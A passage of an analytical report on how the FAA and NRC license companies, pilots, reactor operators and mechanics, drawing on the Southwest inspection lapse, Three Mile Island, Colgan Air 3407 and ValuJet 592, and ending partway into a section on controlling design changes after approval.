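Licensing the company gives a regulator power over executives who set budgets and schedules but don't fly, repair or operate anything. If the regulator only approved equipment and licensed workers, it would have little power over these executives. The FAA, for instance, may deny an airline a certificate if a key manager or major owner held a similar position at another airline and materially contributed to that airline losing its certificate.

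The license also establishes which company is responsible when several share the work. If one airline rents an airplane and crew to another, the FAA decides which of them has operational control and records the decision in both companies' operations specifications. An airline also remains responsible for airplanes it sends out for repair.

However, a company can have every required manager and manual and still not do the work. Routine oversight also creates close relationships between inspectors and managers, and the most serious penalty would hurt passengers and employees who did nothing wrong. All three problems appeared in one case at Southwest Airlines.

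### Southwest Airlines

The FAA issues airworthiness directives, which are binding orders covering every aircraft of a type with an unsafe condition. In 2004, it issued one that required repeated inspections of some older Boeing 737s for cracks in the fuselage. The danger was known from a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines 737 with fatigue cracks lost a large section of its roof in flight and a flight attendant died.

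Southwest missed some of these inspections. According to the FAA, the airline flew 46 airplanes on 59,791 flights between June 18, 2006, and March 14, 2007, without complying with the directive. Southwest discovered the lapse itself and reported it to the FAA on March 15.

The FAA's voluntary disclosure program spares an airline a fine if the airline reports a violation and stops it at once. The FAA supervisor in charge of maintenance oversight at Southwest accepted the report, but he let the airline keep flying the airplanes while it caught up on the inspections. They made another 1,451 flights through March 23. The inspections found cracks in six of the 46 airplanes, by the FAA's count. Southwest maintained that the flights had been safe, and Boeing supported its technical case.

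The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA office had become too close to the airline. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had once worked under the same supervisor. Two FAA inspectors objected and eventually took their complaint to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, almost a year after Southwest's disclosure.

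The friendship between the two men can directly explain only the last 1,451 flights, about 2 percent of the total. The other 98 percent happened before Southwest reported anything. According to the inspector general, the FAA missed them because its office had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with airworthiness directives since 1999. The FAA had the right to inspect at any time but for eight years did not inspect the system that failed.

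Having the required managers was not enough to prevent Southwest's missed inspections either. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* already required the same five posts at the start of 2008. A safety management system might have helped, since its audits are supposed to find such gaps, but a company can also treat an audit as paperwork. According to the FAA's current guidance on certification, inspectors now focus "on what is right and what is working well". They still look for deficiencies, but an inspector who starts by assuming that things are working well could easily have overlooked the missed inspections.

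In 2011, the FAA adopted the two-year restriction on former inspectors who represent airlines, and Congress put it into law the next year. The inspector general also recommended rotating supervisors between airlines, much as the NRC rotates its resident inspectors, but the FAA declined.

In 2009, Southwest settled for $7.5 million and agreed to 13 safety improvements, with another $7.5 million due if it failed to make them. The initial payment equaled about four days of the airline's 2007 profit of $645 million. Revoking its certificate would have grounded roughly 520 airplanes because of violations involving 46. Stricter enforcement can be disruptive even without revocation. When the FAA began checking other airlines' compliance in 2008, American Airlines canceled more than 3,000 flights in a few days to reinspect wiring.

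The FAA had an option between fining Southwest and shutting it down. Operations specifications list each airplane separately, so the agency could have used an emergency amendment to remove the 46 airplanes on the day Southwest reported them. But the local FAA office held the power to make that amendment, and the supervisor there had already agreed to let the airplanes fly.

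## Licensing pilots and reactor operators

The FAA and the NRC test pilots and reactor operators individually before they take the controls, and require further tests for as long as they do the job, because an emergency may leave too little time for a manager or an inspector to step in. A pilot whose airplane is about to stall, or a reactor operator whose plant is losing coolant, may have only seconds or minutes to respond, whereas Southwest's managers had nine months to notice the missed inspections.

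### How a pilot earns and keeps a certificate

American pilots move up through grades. A private pilot, who normally needs at least 40 flight hours, may carry friends but not fly for a living. A commercial pilot may fly for pay, normally after 250 hours. Airline pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours and a minimum age of 23.

Applicants for each of these grades must pass a written test and then a practical test, in which an examiner questions them on the ground and watches them fly. The examiner is often a private individual authorized by the FAA. Applicants for the airline grade must also take a course before the written test. It covers subjects such as stalls, bad weather and high-altitude flight, and includes at least ten hours in simulators or similar devices.

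Pilots add ratings to these certificates. An instrument rating allows flight in cloud. Any jet or large airplane also requires a type rating, which covers a particular design. Someone with 10,000 hours in Boeing 737s still needs a new rating to fly an Airbus A320. The FAA sometimes puts related models under one rating, which reduces training costs but depends on the models being alike. The 737 MAX shared a rating with older 737s, so pilots could move to it after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS.

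A pilot certificate never expires, but pilots may use it only while they keep up with the required checks. An airline captain must pass a medical examination every 12 months, or every six months from age 40. Under the traditional rules, captains also train or take a check in a simulator at least every six months, and a check pilot observes them on a flight once a year. Many airlines instead follow an FAA-approved alternative with its own schedule. Check pilots usually work for the airline, so airlines largely examine their own crews.

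### How a reactor operator earns and keeps a license

A student pilot can pay for lessons and apply alone, but a reactor operator needs an employer's sponsorship. Under eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), the company must certify that it needs another operator and ask the NRC to examine the applicant. The applicant must also have performed at least five significant maneuvers that change the reactor's power or the state of its chain reaction, at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces its control room.

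The written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with exercises, usually in the simulator. It samples 13 abilities, including responding to alarms, removing heat from the core and working as part of a control-room team. The company may draft both tests, but the NRC grades the operating test. Applicants must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after any later one.

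Senior operators answer questions on seven more subjects, such as the limits in the plant's license and how to choose the right procedure as conditions change. They may direct other operators and supervise fuel loading. In an emergency, the company may depart from its license if no action the license allows would clearly protect the public, but a senior operator must approve this first. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* keeps this rule in Part 53. An airline captain may similarly break flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

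Operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their licenses active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume. They also have a medical examination every two years, an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle of up to 24 months. The company usually gives these tests, although the NRC may give its own. The NRC renews a license after six years only if it finds that the operator has performed well and that the plant still needs a licensed operator.

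While the NRC was writing Part 53, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, asked for operator licenses tied to a reactor design, similar to pilots' type ratings. The NRC (2026) refused because companies that run the same type of reactor may have different procedures, training and reporting lines. But it agreed that one operator license could cover several comparable reactors, even at distant sites, if the same company holds all the facility licenses.

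The NRC's reason is only partly convincing. Airlines also have different procedures, but the FAA lets pilots keep their type ratings when they change airlines and requires the new airline to train them. A better reason is that American reactors differ from one another far more than airplanes of the same type do. That reason will weaken if factories start producing identical reactors.

### Three Mile Island

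On March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received an electrical signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

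Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water, but the operators soon cut back the flow. They had been trained not to let water fill the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, and its gauge showed the level rising. The gauge was misleading because steam forming in the cooling system kept the pressurizer full while the system as a whole lost water. About half the core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

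President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded in October 1979 that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. But it found that their training had prepared them badly for serious accidents and that the manufacturer's simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced. More than 100 control room alarms went off within minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The commission judged that the utility's management lacked the expertise and staff to run the plant properly, and it strongly criticized the NRC.

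In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. That reactor was at low power and suffered no serious harm. An engineer at the company saw the danger and urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

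Three Mile Island's license candidates had scored above the national average, so the NRC had not let unusually weak applicants through. This is the most troubling finding for anyone who relies on examinations. The NRC's examination, the utility's training and the manufacturer's simulator all left out the same kind of accident, so making any of them more rigorous would have helped little without also changing the content.

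In 1980, the NRC raised the overall passing grade on the written examination from 70 to 80 percent and added questions on heat transfer and fluid flow. It also required each shift to have access to an adviser with engineering training. Utilities rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out the cause. They also reviewed their control rooms for confusing displays. The standard list of yearly exercises in eCFR now includes large and small leaks and the behavior of reactor coolant at its boiling point, which had misled the crew at Three Mile Island in 1979.

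Testing also depends on honesty. In 1981, two operators at Three Mile Island cheated on NRC licensing examinations, and the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut later admitted making false statements about its candidates. The NRC's rules now forbid anything that compromises an examination, regardless of intent.

### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 slowed too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. The pilots' control columns began to shake, warning that the wings were about to stall, or lose much of their lift. The captain should have lowered the nose and applied full power, but he pulled his column back. When an automatic device pushed the column forward to help the airplane recover, he pulled back again. The airplane hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

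The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's response. It also cited the crew's failure to watch their speed, their irrelevant conversation during the approach and Colgan's procedures for choosing speeds in icy conditions. Fatigue had probably affected both pilots, though the NTSB could not say how much. Colgan's simulator training had covered the early signs of a stall but had not given these pilots practice with the device that pushed the column forward.

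The captain had 3,379 flight hours and the copilot 2,244. Before joining Colgan, the captain had failed three FAA flight tests and passed each on a later attempt, but he told the airline about only one failure. Unlike reactor operators, pilots who fail a test have no set waiting period. They can retake it as soon as an instructor has given them more training and certified that they are ready. The certificate doesn't show how many attempts a pilot needed.

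In 2010, Congress required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. Copilots had previously needed only a commercial certificate, which they could earn with about 250 hours of flight time. The new requirement took effect in 2013, when the FAA also created a restricted version of the certificate for copilots with fewer than 1,500 hours. Military pilots need 750 hours for the restricted certificate, and graduates of approved college programs need 1,000 or 1,250.

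Supporters, including the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, argue that flying experience exposes pilots to bad weather, equipment trouble and their own mistakes before they carry airline passengers. The higher certificate also requires harder tests, and the copilot in the Colgan crash held only a commercial certificate. Supporters can also point out that no American airline had another crash with many deaths until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

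Opponents, led by the regional airlines, reply that both Colgan pilots would have met the hours requirement. New pilots often build hours by teaching beginners or towing banners in small airplanes, which gives them little practice working in a crew or flying a jet. Opponents would rather give more credit for structured training, as many other countries do. They also argue that the cost keeps people out of the profession and leaves small towns with fewer flights. Congress kept the 1,500-hour requirement when it renewed the FAA's authority in 2024.

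The opponents are right that the Colgan crash is poor evidence for an hours requirement, although experience may still prevent other accidents. It is hard to tell from the safety record since 2009 whether the requirement has helped, because the 2010 law also led to new rest rules, practice at recovering from full stalls and a database of pilots' records. Those changes more directly address what went wrong at Colgan, which had put a captain in command without knowing his full test history. The database came last, and the FAA did not issue its final rule on it until 2021, twelve years after the crash.

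### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

Part 53 lets some plants use the generally licensed operators described earlier. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* restricts them to plants whose designs meet five conditions, which the NRC checks when it approves the facility's license. In plain terms:

- The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on anyone to act to limit an accident.
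- The risk analysis shows that this holds across the accidents the applicant must study.
- No function needed for safety depends on an action the analysis credits to a person.
- The safety features need no manual operation when equipment fails, and credible human mistakes cannot disable them.
- The plant needs no important human action for adequate defense in depth.

The fourth condition would have excluded Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps started automatically but the operators could turn them down. It also excludes plants that rely only on software to prevent human error. A member of the public asked the NRC to accept digital controls as a qualifying feature, but the NRC declined because it wanted highly robust protection, such as the inherent features of a design.

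At a plant that qualifies, the license comes with the job under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. The company takes over most of what the NRC does for other operators, as eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* explains:

| Task | Individually licensed operator (Part 55) | Generally licensed operator (Part 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets a license | NRC, after an application | The rule itself; the company decides who qualifies for the job |
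| First examination | NRC approves each examination and grades the operating test | Company writes and grades it under a program the NRC has approved |
| Later examinations | Operating test every year; written test in each cycle of up to 24 months | At intervals the company proposes and the NRC approves |
| Excusing someone from an examination | NRC decides | Company decides, under its approved program |
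| Staying in practice | Minimum number of shifts every three months | Company designs its own program |
| End of the license | After six years unless renewed, or on leaving the company | On leaving the job |

The NRC can still attend examinations, inspect the records and suspend an individual's license. If an operator fails a later examination, the company must take them off operating duties until they have retrained and passed. One commenter wanted the NRC to treat these operators like the plant's other workers, whose training programs do not need its advance approval, but the NRC refused because it wanted uniform licensing conditions. It also refused to drop the annual list of names, explaining that it would oversee these plants less but still needed to know who held a license.

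The Code of Federal Regulations still requires these operators to be able to start a reactor shutdown, evaluate emergency conditions and direct maintenance staff. They may also approve an emergency departure from the plant's license, as a senior operator would elsewhere. This is a sensible backup, but the person who has to improvise when the safety analysis turns out to be wrong may have passed only the company's own examination. The reduced oversight is therefore sound only if the analysis behind the five conditions is correct.

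### Drones without certificated pilots

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make a larger change by letting drones of up to 1,320 pounds fly beyond the operator's sight without requiring anyone to hold a pilot certificate. Under the existing rules for small commercial drones, someone with a remote pilot certificate must fly the drone or supervise the person who does, and normally has to keep it in view.

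The operating company would instead need a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. A certificate would also require a safety management system. The company would appoint an operations supervisor to be responsible for safety and flight coordinators to monitor the drones. It would itself make sure that these people were qualified. The drones would fly largely automatically, so a coordinator might command one to land or turn back but would not steer it by hand.

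Part 108 is still a proposal. The FAA published it on August 7, 2025, and sent a final version to the White House for review on July 10, 2026. The law gave the FAA until December 7 to issue the rule, and as that date approached, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the review was still under way. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, said the final rule will closely follow what the public has seen. That suggests it will drop the pilot certificate, but he did not mention the certificate specifically.

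If drones fly without pilots, software would take over much of the work of avoiding collisions, and the pilots of other aircraft would take on some of it. AVweb reports that under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not electronically broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, though not near airports or in the busiest airspace. A small drone can be very hard to see from a cockpit, so the proposal would require licensed pilots to give way without ensuring that they can do so in time. The Government Accountability Office has also found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

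### When a personal license matters most

Both exceptions suggest that a personal license matters most where a person must act correctly and in time. This explains why an airline captain faces so many tests and why the NRC would accept fewer for someone watching a reactor that can protect itself. But regulators also need to consider whether a person can make matters worse. At Three Mile Island and in the Colgan crash, an automatic system had begun to respond correctly, and a licensed person overrode it. Part 53 addresses this risk directly. Part 108 partly addresses it by giving coordinators few controls, although a coordinator could still launch a drone into bad weather.

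The two accidents also suggest that a personal license is useful mainly because of the training and testing behind it. The Colgan captain was trying to save his own life, so the threat of losing his certificate could not have motivated him further. That threat is more useful against deliberate misconduct, such as cheating or drinking on duty. A register of names and a power to suspend people may be enough where misconduct is the main worry, but where people could fail under pressure, the regulator needs to know what they have practiced.

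Automation moves some of the need for competence from the operator to the engineers who design the system. Neither the FAA nor the NRC requires most of those engineers to hold a personal license, so the agencies check their work by approving the product and overseeing the company. Those checks failed on the 737 MAX, and the pilots had to deal with the results. A regulator that drops a personal license because a machine now does the job should therefore examine the machine more closely.

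Aircraft mechanics do not fit the principle well. The FAA licenses them individually, even though they rarely have to act within seconds and someone else can often inspect their work before the airplane flies. A better explanation for their licenses is that a mistake can stay hidden behind a panel long after the mechanic has signed for the job.

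## Overseeing maintenance: mechanics, repair stations and ValuJet 592

Many of the people who repair airliners have no license. American rules are stricter about who may supervise the work and who may sign the airplane back into service, because that signature may be the last check before passengers board. Airlines also pay other companies to do much of their maintenance, so a mistake can happen in a hangar the airline doesn't run.

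### Who may do the work and who may sign for it

The FAA issues mechanic certificates with ratings for the airframe, the powerplant (mainly the engines) or both. Applicants must be at least 18 and either graduate from an FAA-approved maintenance school or have practical experience, 18 months for one rating or 30 months for both. They then take written, oral and practical tests. The certificate never expires, and mechanics keep it when they change employers. To use it, they must normally have worked in the trade for at least six months of the past two years. They generally may not approve a kind of job they have never done.

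A repairman certificate is narrower, covering only a particular job, such as overhauling landing gear, for a particular airline or repair station. The employer recommends the worker, and the FAA requires 18 months' experience or suitable training but gives no test. Like a reactor operator's license, the certificate ends when the worker leaves the employer.

To certify a repair station, the FAA reviews its building, tools, technical data, quality controls and training program, and then limits it to certain kinds of work. Many of the station's workers need no certificate, because the station decides whether they are competent. In the United States, its supervisors and the people who approve finished work must be certificated mechanics or repairmen.

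This arrangement lets a station hire an upholsterer or a sheet-metal worker without requiring them to learn about engines, but it also means a few license holders may be responsible for a large and changing workforce. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain ValuJet Airlines Flight 592 DC-9-32, N904VJ* (1997) gives figures for SabreTech, a Miami repair station that overhauled three airplanes for ValuJet in 1996. Of the 587 people who worked on them, 252, or 43 percent, held a mechanic certificate. Three-quarters of the 587 came from outside labor suppliers, and SabreTech relied on those suppliers to make sure their workers had the right licenses or experience.

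Each airline must list the maintenance tasks that could endanger a flight if done badly, and a second qualified person, who did not do the work, must inspect the result.

### Why the airline stays responsible

An airline stays responsible for repairs it contracts out, partly because the repair station follows the airline's maintenance program and because only the airline sees the whole history of an airplane that several contractors may have worked on. The station must still do the work properly and can lose its own certificate if it doesn't.

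The airline also chooses the contractor, the price and the deadline. ValuJet's contract with SabreTech, for example, credited the airline $2,500 for each day that SabreTech was late returning an airplane. If responsibility passed to the contractor along with the work, an airline could press for speed and leave the contractor to answer for the consequences.

### The oxygen generators

ValuJet was a low-fare airline that began flying in October 1993 with two airplanes and had 52 by May 1996. It could do only the lighter checks in its own hangars, so it used three contractors, including SabreTech, for heavy maintenance. In early 1996, it bought three used MD-80s and sent them to SabreTech. Most of the oxygen generators on two of them were past their 12-year service life, and ValuJet told SabreTech to replace all the generators on both airplanes.

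These generators are steel cylinders, nine or ten inches long, that supply oxygen to the emergency masks above passengers' seats. Pulling a mask down removes a pin, which lets a spring drive a striker into a small explosive charge. The charge starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and can heat the outside of the cylinder to about 500 degrees Fahrenheit. The maintenance instructions therefore required mechanics to put a safety cap over the charge of any unused generator they removed.

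SabreTech's crews removed about 144 generators, nearly all of them unused, and did not cap any. SabreTech's Miami station had not done this job before and kept no caps in stock. The contract apparently required ValuJet to supply unusual parts like these, but SabreTech never asked for them. The NTSB concluded that caps would very likely have kept the generators from going off.

ValuJet had the first chance to prevent this, because it supplied the work card, the list of steps that mechanics sign as they finish them. The card mentioned the caps and included a warning about the heat, but it left out the manufacturer's last step, on storage and disposal, which was to set off every generator and let it burn out before throwing it away. Alaska Airlines' card for the same job included that instruction. ValuJet had bought its card as part of a package from the manufacturer and had never used it before.

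A different certificated mechanic signed the card for each airplane. The one who signed for the first knew that the generators needed caps and had seen some go off. He told investigators that the mechanics had been working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and that when he signed he was thinking about the airplane that had received the new generators. The mechanic who signed for the second airplane had removed only about ten of its generators. He said his lead mechanic had told him to "go out there and sell this job", which he took to mean getting the signatures.

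Both men were judging whether the MD-80s were fit to fly, and the missing caps did not make those airplanes less safe. The dangerous parts were now in cardboard boxes on a nearby rack. A mechanic signs to certify the airplane under repair, so the signature offers little protection against a part that could harm another airplane.

ValuJet's card did not require an inspector's signature, because the airline had not listed the job among those that needed a second check. A separate SabreTech card did require one. The inspector who signed it for the first airplane also knew about the missing caps, but said a lead mechanic had assured him the parts department would take care of them. He never checked, so his signature was not independent of the work he was inspecting.

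ValuJet also had three representatives at SabreTech, although the contract barred them from supervising SabreTech's workers. One noticed uncapped generators around April and, by his account, warned several employees there that the generators were dangerous. He said it took more than three weeks to get a box of them moved. The SabreTech inspector, supervisor and project manager he named denied that he had spoken to them. Even by his own account, he did not follow up on the caps or find out where the box had gone.

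### From the hangar to the airplane

The box and four others ended up on the floor of SabreTech's shipping area. SabreTech had no written procedure requiring anyone who left items there to explain what they were. A mechanic who had asked about the caps carried in three of the boxes and told nobody what they contained.

In early May, a potential customer was coming to inspect the station, and the logistics director told the staff to clear the floor. A stock clerk offered to prepare the boxes for shipment to ValuJet in Atlanta. He believed the director had agreed, but the director denied giving permission to ship the boxes. The contract required SabreTech to keep removed parts until ValuJet decided in writing what to do with them. ValuJet planned to decide on Monday, May 13, when to send someone to look at the parts.

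The clerk laid the generators end to end, added bubble wrap and labeled the boxes "aircraft parts". Most of the generators carried green tags, which at SabreTech meant "repairable". He thought the tags meant that the generators were empty, and he did not read the entries saying that they were out of date. A colleague then wrote "Oxy Cannisters" on the shipping ticket, followed by "Empty" in quotation marks.

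A red tag, for scrapped parts, would have been correct, but the NTSB doubted that it would have changed anything, since the clerk sent parts with either tag back to customers. Training the clerk would have been more useful. SabreTech had hired a specialist firm to pack hazardous goods, and he could have called it directly, but nobody had taught him to recognize that these parts were hazardous. His job required no license, so the only safeguards for his training were SabreTech's own certificate and procedures.

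On May 11, a SabreTech driver delivered the boxes to ValuJet's ramp at the Miami airport. ValuJet had no authority to carry hazardous materials and had trained its ramp agents to recognize and refuse them. But the labels and the ticket carried no hazard warning, and neither the agents nor the pilots questioned the word "Empty". The lead agent showed the first officer the ticket and asked for approval to load the shipment. The first officer held a mechanic certificate as well as a pilot certificate, but the two men did not discuss what the ticket said about the canisters. Another agent stacked the boxes on and around some airplane tires without securing them, and heard a clink as he did so.

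Flight 592, a DC-9 bound for Atlanta, took off at about 2:04 p.m. Six minutes later, the cockpit recorder picked up an unexplained sound, and within half a minute people were shouting about a fire. The pilots turned back toward Miami, but the fire probably destroyed their controls. The airplane crashed into the Everglades less than four minutes after the sound, killing all 110 people on board.

### The cargo hold

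The generators were in a class D cargo hold, which had no smoke detector or fire extinguisher. FAA rules allowed this because the hold was supposed to seal tightly enough for a fire to use up the oxygen and go out, but oxygen generators release more oxygen when heated.

In one of the NTSB's fire tests, the temperature at the ceiling of a similar hold reached about 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit ten minutes after investigators set off a generator, and a tire burst at 16 minutes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the head of the FAA, concluded that the first sound on flight 592's recorder was most likely a bursting tire. If the fire on the flight had developed at the same speed as in the test, it would have begun about ten minutes before takeoff, when a smoke alarm could have kept the airplane on the ground. This timing is very uncertain, because the test did not exactly reproduce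 the accident and two other attempts produced only smoke.

The FAA had known about the weakness for years. In 1988, chemicals that a shipper had not declared as hazardous started a fire in the class D hold of an American Airlines jet approaching Nashville. The airplane landed safely, and the NTSB urged the FAA to require detectors and extinguishers in all such holds. The FAA refused in 1993 because it estimated that airlines would have to spend more than $350 million, which it thought outweighed the benefits. It also argued that the equipment would do little against a severe fire fed by illegally shipped chemicals.

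The NTSB accepted that an extinguisher might not have put out the ValuJet fire, but concluded that an early warning and a slower fire would probably have given the pilots time to land. This seems a better argument than the FAA's. The FAA had asked whether the equipment could stop the worst fires, but slowing one might have been enough.

The NTSB named three probable causes. SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance, and the FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D holds. Several license holders could have prevented the accident, but most of them would have had to know what was in the boxes, while a smoke detector would have worked regardless of how the boxes were labeled.

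In May 1996, the government temporarily banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger airplanes, and it later made the ban permanent. The ban depended on people recognizing the generators, and the NTSB reported that some were later carried on a Continental Airlines passenger flight. In February 1998, the FAA required airlines to install smoke detectors and fire suppression in the class D holds of passenger airplanes within three years.

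### What the FAA knew, and the grounding

FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between its certification in 1993 and the crash. But no inspector responsible for overseeing ValuJet's maintenance completed an inspection of SabreTech during that time. One started an inspection in January 1996 but left after two or three hours to deal with a problem at another contractor.

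The FAA inspector assigned to SabreTech visited about every week to ten days but was also responsible for 20 other repair stations and several aircraft operators. The FAA's database did not reliably link a fault at a repair station to the airline whose airplane was there, so the airline's inspector might never hear of it. The FAA had licensed both ValuJet and SabreTech but had not made anyone responsible for overseeing what passed between them.

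ValuJet's rapid growth made this harder. The head of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors, but his superiors refused because a staffing formula showed that the office might already have too many. The formula did not account for how fast an airline was growing.

On February 14, 1996, an FAA headquarters unit recommended considering an immediate recertification of ValuJet, which would have required the airline to qualify for its certificate again. In its report, the unit counted 46 violations by ValuJet since 1993. The unit's manager said he had personally delivered the report to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he had not known of it before the crash. Neither the Atlanta office nor ValuJet received a copy.

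The Atlanta office began a 120-day special inspection of ValuJet in February and told the airline that it did not seem to have the structure to handle its growth. The office also amended ValuJet's operations specifications to list its airplanes and airports individually, which the NTSB described as halting the airline's growth. Even so, ValuJet added the three MD-80s from SabreTech to the list between April 26 and May 7. By May 1, inspectors had made 306 checks as part of the special inspection, but none at SabreTech or any other heavy-maintenance contractor.

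On June 18, five weeks after the crash, ValuJet signed a consent order, which settled the FAA's case without a formal revocation. The airline agreed to pay $2 million toward the agency's costs and to stop flying until the FAA found it fit. A week later, Representative Bud Shuster recalled in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996) that the head of the FAA had told him on June 11 that ValuJet was safe. He asked why the FAA had not grounded the airline six months earlier if it was unsafe. Representative James Oberstar pointed out that at least 13 of the 34 incidents cited in the order had happened before the crash.

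Shuster suspected that politics had influenced the decision. The FAA could reply that its inspectors learned much more in the month after the crash, when they examined ValuJet's contractors and found one working without the right cards and another using outdated ones. But that reply also counts against the agency, because its inspectors could have visited those contractors before the crash.

The order closed the airline only temporarily. The FAA returned ValuJet's certificate on August 29, after reviewing its maintenance program, retesting its pilots and checking each airplane. ValuJet resumed flying on September 30 under a plan that allowed up to nine airplanes at first, down from 51, with far fewer contractors and one DC-9 cabin and equipment configuration instead of 11. The airline had a better chance of supervising this smaller operation.

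### The prosecution of SabreTech

SabreTech surrendered its Miami certificate in January 1997. In 1999, a federal grand jury indicted the company and three former employees. That December, a jury convicted the company on eight counts of recklessly causing the transport of hazardous materials and one count of failing to train its staff to handle them. The jury acquitted two of the employees, and the third had fled before the trial. The judge ordered SabreTech to pay a $2 million fine and $9 million in restitution.

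In 2001, a federal appeals court reversed the eight recklessness convictions, holding that the law prosecutors had used did not make a reckless breach of those rules a crime. It upheld the conviction for failing to train. The trial court later reduced the fine to $500,000 and dropped the restitution.

The surviving conviction fits the accident fairly well, since the stock clerk had received no training that would have helped him. But criminal cases can make the next investigation harder. Several SabreTech employees told the NTSB that they had known about the missing caps, and people who expect to be prosecuted may be less frank.

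### Outsourcing since 1996

After the crash, the FAA required airlines to audit contractors before using them for heavy maintenance and to list them in their operations specifications. FAA inspectors also had to visit those contractors, but the NTSB learned that one visit would satisfy the requirement. A 2015 rule also requires airlines to be directly in charge of important contracted work, to have written procedures for overseeing it and to regularly send the FAA an updated list of the companies that do it.

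Meanwhile, airlines contracted out much more of their maintenance. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, large American airlines spent 37 percent of their maintenance budgets on outside companies in 1996 and 47 percent in 2002. The share of heavy checks contracted out grew faster, rising at nine major airlines from 34 percent in 2003 to 71 percent in 2007.

The inspector general found that FAA oversight had not kept up. In 2003, he reported that the FAA had inspected one airline's own maintenance 400 times in a year but the repair stations it used only seven times, even though the airline spent almost half of its maintenance budget on outside work. The imbalance at ValuJet had been much the same. A 2013 report found that the FAA still concentrated on completing mandatory inspections instead of inspecting the repair stations that posed the greatest risk.

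Some of the work goes to FAA-certificated repair stations abroad. The FAA has to renew their certificates periodically, while those of American stations do not expire. Supervisors at the foreign stations, and the people who approve finished work there, do not need American mechanic or repairman certificates if they have suitable training or experience. An airline can therefore have the same check done under the same maintenance program in either place, but the licenses required of the people responsible for it differ.

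Mechanics who work on airliners in the United States face random drug and alcohol tests, but the FAA did not require these tests at foreign stations. In 2012 Congress told the agency to write a rule requiring them, and the FAA issued the final version in December 2024. Foreign stations that maintain American airliners have until December 2027 to start testing. They can use their own country's program if the FAA recognizes it, or ask for a waiver if local law conflicts with the rule.

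Unions such as the Transport Workers Union and the Teamsters want the same standards wherever the work is done. They argue that foreign stations employ fewer certificated mechanics, that surprise inspections are harder to arrange abroad and that airlines use these differences to save money. The unions have an interest in keeping the jobs in the United States, but the differences they describe are real.

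The Aeronautical Repair Station Association, the repair industry's trade group, replies that nobody has shown contracted work to be less safe. Fatal accidents became much rarer while outsourcing grew. The association also opposed the drug-testing rule, arguing that regulators had not shown a safety problem that would justify the cost.

Individual cases don't settle whether contract maintenance is less safe than an airline's own, because both have failed. In January 2003, an Air Midwest commuter airplane crashed in Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 21 people, after a contract mechanic misadjusted the controls that raise and lower the nose. The inspector who checked the work had also been training the mechanic, and the NTSB faulted the airline for lack of oversight. But Alaska Airlines' own maintenance program was to blame for the crash of flight 261 off California in January 2000, which killed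 88 people. The airline had waited too long between greasings of a part that held the tail surface in position. Southwest's missed crack inspections were also the airline's own failure.

The association is therefore right that the evidence does not show contracting to be more dangerous in itself, but accidents are too rare to prove that it isn't. A fair comparison would need to count the mistakes found after similar checks at airline hangars, American repair stations and foreign ones. The unions have stronger evidence for their complaint about oversight, because the inspector general measured how rarely the FAA visited some of the places doing the work.

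## Controlling changes after approval

Maintenance returns an airplane or a reactor to the condition the regulator approved. Owners also change that condition, for example by fitting new engines, replacing major equipment or loading new software. After enough changes, the original approval would no longer match the machine, so both agencies also control changes. The procedure depends on what starts the change.

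| What starts the change | Nuclear procedure | Aviation procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The holder wants it | The company's own evaluation under section 50.59, or a license amendment | Approval of a minor or major design change |
| The regulator finds a danger | An order or new rule, limited by the backfit rule | An airworthiness directive |
| A term runs out | License renewal | None for a design, because type certificates do not expire |

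### What a nuclear plant may change without asking

A plant's licensing basis is the design, analyses and commitments on which its license rests. Much of it is in the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would cope with a set of possible accidents. Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules lets the company change what the report describes without asking, as long as the change passes a test that the company applies itself. NRC guidance takes the steps in roughly this order:

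1. Does another rule set more specific criteria for this kind of change? If so, the company follows that rule.
2. Does the change affect something the plant is designed to do, the way the plant does it, or an analysis showing that it can? If not, the company may go ahead.
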